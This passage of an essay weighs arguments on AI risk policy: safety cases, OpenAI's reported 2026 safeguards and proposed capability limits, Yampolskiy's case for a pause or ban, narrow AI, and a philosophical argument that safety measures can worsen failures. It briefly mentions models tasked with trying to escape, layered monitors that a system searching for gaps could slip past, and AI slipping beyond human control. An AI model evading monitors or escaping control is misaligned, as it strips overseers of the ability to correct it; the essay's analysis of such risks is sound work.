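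"Acceptably" makes the standard a risk limit rather than certainty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, in development as well as deployment. Somebody who writes a safety case therefore already grants that proof beyond doubt is unavailable. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept and what evidence would show that a system is within the limit.

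OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

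It also relies on four layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. The layers protect much less well if they all miss the same dangerous actions, and a system searching for gaps would look for those actions. A safety case for a superintelligence would have to argue that the layers don't share a blind spot, which is harder than arguing that each one usually works.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as people grow more confident in the safeguards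 and as human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time they passed a capability threshold. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

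OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to TechCrunch, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, grants that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity measures capability, not danger, so someone would still have to work out how much risk each value implies. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

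A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It said this had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards.

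Yampolskiy described the same problem to Fridman in 2024. A company that is 1% better than its rivals captures more of the profits, so taking the risk can be worth it for the company even if society loses. Another reason for common standards is that risk adds up across companies. If five companies each train four frontier models a year, they will have trained 100 after five years. Even if every model meets a limit of 0.1%, the total risk is about 9.5%, assuming the risks are independent. To keep the total at 0.1%, each model would have to stay below about 0.001%, and no company could work out that limit by looking only at its own plans.

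### A pause that might never end

When Fridman asked whether he favoured a six-month pause or a complete halt, Yampolskiy answered that the pause should last until people have certain safety capabilities, not for a set time. These include being able to explain how the system works, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, control it, verify it, and communicate with it without ambiguity. If he is right that people will never have these capabilities, he said, the pause "becomes a permanent ban", and if Fridman is right that they can get there, they should go ahead as soon as they do.

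People who disagree about whether safe superintelligence is possible could all accept a conditional pause. If Yampolskiy is right that it is impossible, the pause would forbid exactly the same systems as a ban, forever. The ban would forbid more only if he is wrong, and then it would rule out a system that people could safely have built.

A defender might still prefer the ban because reviewers make mistakes. If safety is impossible, every company that claims to have achieved it is wrong, and a reviewer who approves one false claim in a hundred has about a 40% chance of approving at least one of the first fifty. Under a ban, there would be no claims to review. But if there is a fair chance that somebody could build a safe system, a permanent ban would give up that system's benefits. A great danger justifies waiting for a safe system, but a permanent ban also requires confidence that nobody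 could ever build one.

Yampolskiy has that confidence, and by 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban. The show notes for The Great Simplification describe his figure of ninety-nine percent as an impossibility claim, not a calibrated forecast. But the support for impossibility is weaker than you would expect from that figure. He told Fridman about a survey he had co-written of some 50 impossibility results that "may or may not be relevant", and said there weren't enough researchers to find out. Rice's theorem, one of the limits he relies on, doesn't rule out a safety proof for a particular system.

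The condition for ending the pause is also unclear. Yampolskiy told Fridman that with superintelligence, "we need to be a hundred percent indefinitely". If the pause ends only when that standard is met, it is a ban from the start, because he holds that no verifier can deliver a hundred percent even for a mathematical theorem. No discovery could then show that Fridman was right. If the condition is the confidence engineers have in nuclear power plant software, the pause might end. When Fridman asked whether anyone could write the condition down precisely, Yampolskiy gave his list of abilities but did not say how good each would have to be.

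The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 call, which Großmann quotes, has the same form. The institute wants everyone to halt work on AI until researchers have solved alignment. The demand makes sense even if they never do, but an institute that thought alignment impossible would hardly ask people to wait for it. The institute therefore intends the halt to be temporary, though it covers more than Yampolskiy's ban, which would still let people build AI for particular tasks.

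Großmann objects that the institute treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. He doubts that anyone can guarantee it for a complex system in open-ended conditions, but he doesn't ask for a ban. He worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures people need now. He wants people to monitor how AI affects society, keep reassessing which uses to restrict, and hold those who deploy AI agents responsible for what the agents do. This approach works only if people survive their mistakes. So proving that a guarantee is impossible isn't enough to justify a ban. A defender also has to show that continuing to manage the risk would fail, which depends on the claim that there is no second chance rather than on the theorems.

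Yampolskiy is also pessimistic about enforcement. He told Fridman that a pause in one country leaves others free to continue, and that regulation won't help once people can train such a model on a desktop computer. He still supports regulation because red tape slows companies down and moves money from computing to lawyers.

### Narrow AI and the demand for certainty

Yampolskiy wants people to build narrow AI instead, meaning systems for particular tasks. His example is protein folding, where researchers made great progress with a system that doesn't also play chess. He told Fridman that narrow systems could provide most of the benefits people want, and compared dividing the work among them to dividing a government into branches so that nobody has complete power.

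This is hard to reconcile with his concession that nobody can verify any software with certainty, including narrow AI. He also has a low opinion of ordinary software in practice. He told Fridman that the makers of word processors and tax programs have users click "I agree" and so give up the right to sue. He meant this as a warning that companies that can't make a word processor reliable are unlikely to do better with something far more complex, but it also shows how much software people use without any proof.

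The preference for narrow AI makes sense if it rests on stakes, since Yampolskiy expects the damage from a failure to grow with a system's abilities. A tic-tac-toe program may lose a game it should have drawn, and a spell checker may misspell a word, but people can tolerate these failures.

Narrow AI also strengthens the first premise in a way that Yampolskiy doesn't mention. If the loss from a failed superintelligence would be a thousand times the gain from a successful one, the acceptable risk is about 0.1%. But if narrow systems can deliver nine tenths of that gain without the danger, superintelligence adds only the last tenth, and the acceptable risk falls to about 0.01%. This argument for narrow AI doesn't depend on whether anyone can verify narrow systems.

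The stakes don't depend only on whether a system is narrow or general, though. A program that only controls nuclear missiles is as narrow as a chess program but could do far more damage. A system that only designs proteins might design a toxin, while a general assistant with no internet access and a few minutes to answer each question may be able to do little harm. Generality is still a reasonable warning sign, because a general system can find ways of doing harm that its makers never considered. But someone who cares about stakes should look at the damage a system could do and what it has access to, and so should restrict some narrow systems more tightly than some general ones.

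Demanding certainty would rule out the narrow systems too, along with much else that people accept. Yampolskiy asked Fridman whether anyone would allow cars if they were invented today and killed 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the real number at 30,000 to 40,000. People still drive, although no car maker could promise zero deaths.

It is more plausible that the required evidence rises steadily with the possible loss, which is a risk limit, than that it jumps to certainty above some level of stakes. If a defender demanded certainty only for systems that could kill everyone, a system that could kill seven billion people would need only good evidence, while one that could kill eight billion would need certainty, which nobody has ever had.

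### When a safety measure makes the fall worse

Some philosophers argue that if failure is certain, people shouldn't try to make AI safer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine that you are watching a rock climber who you are sure will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because it would help her climb higher, and a fall from there might kill her, while a fall now might only break a few bones.

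They apply this to AI in four steps:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power you should expect AI to have reached by the first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. A failure here means something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the conclusion as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the result is hard to believe. They say the reasoning doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking your front door, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time and locks don't help anyone develop more powerful methods of burglary.

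The argument still holds if its first step is somewhat doubtful. Suppose that without a safety measure AI is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people, and that with the measure it either never fails or fails later and kills a billion. The later failure kills 100,000 times as many people, so the measure reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of failure below one in 100,000.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways out, one of which is the optimist's. The optimist rejects step 1 and hopes that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety requires precision, whereas almost any random use of great power does damage. Greater precision can be disproportionately hard to achieve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even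 if people use AI to improve their safeguards as fast as the danger grows, the balance will still fluctuate, and one bad moment is enough for a catastrophe.

Someone who favours mitigation rejects step 2 and tries to limit the harm from a failure, as a net limits the harm from a fall. The argument's defenders reply that the same fallible people would have to hold the net, and that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. They allow that measures which both prevent failures and limit their harm might be a good idea, like handles fixed to a cliff that help a climber up and give her something to grab as she falls.

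Step 3 considers only the first failure, but a holist also counts the later ones. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much bigger. Defenders of the argument agree about the terrorist, but answer that the later AI disasters aren't certain in the same way, and that saving people along the way might bring the final disaster sooner by attracting more money to AI. A holist might also say that the benefits of AI outweigh even the final disaster, but the defenders consider relying on that a dangerous gamble.

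Another holist hopes that people will learn from a serious failure. They reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This isn't convincing, because the holist's point is that one climb can change the next. They also admit they have no conclusive argument against somebody who thinks one bad fall would end all climbing. Yampolskiy would side with them for a different reason. He told Fridman that accidents work like vaccines, because after one that kills 12 people, everybody can see that the world is still there, and the research continues.

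OpenAI's experience in 2026 is better evidence that people can learn without a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and afterwards OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and extended its monitoring. Monitors can help people learn in this way, and they may also detect a problem while there is still time to stop it.

This argument is a problem for Yampolskiy himself, because he accepts most of its premises. He thinks failure is practically certain and that the damage grows with a system's power. He also told Fridman that it is very hard to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. For instance, if people could explain a neural network well enough to turn it into ordinary code, the system could improve itself much more easily. Yet he also said that any work on safety seems like a good idea at the moment, because nobody is slowing down.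 According to Cappelen and colleagues, safety work does the most harm when nobody is slowing down.

A ban gets a defender of the stakes reply out of the difficulty, because AI stopped early can't fail at a higher level of capability, just as a climber who comes down at four feet can't fall from forty. Cappelen and colleagues compare giving the climber chalk, which lets her get higher before she falls, with not giving it, and mention a ban on certain kinds of research only as a possible consequence. A limit on capability would also help, if people kept to it, because safety measures couldn't then let AI become more capable than the limit before its first failure. OpenAI's proposal is weaker, because its limits would rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. If that confidence were mistaken, the safeguards would have acted like chalk, letting AI become more capable before it failed.

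The argument also changes once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. A climber already high enough to die from a fall gains nothing by falling sooner. Cappelen and colleagues grant that if there is a greatest possible loss, their reasoning applies only up to that point. They doubt that extinction is the greatest possible loss, because an AI could also torture people indefinitely. But for a defender who considers extinction the worst outcome, a safeguard that delays such a system's failure by ten years gives everyone ten more years to live.
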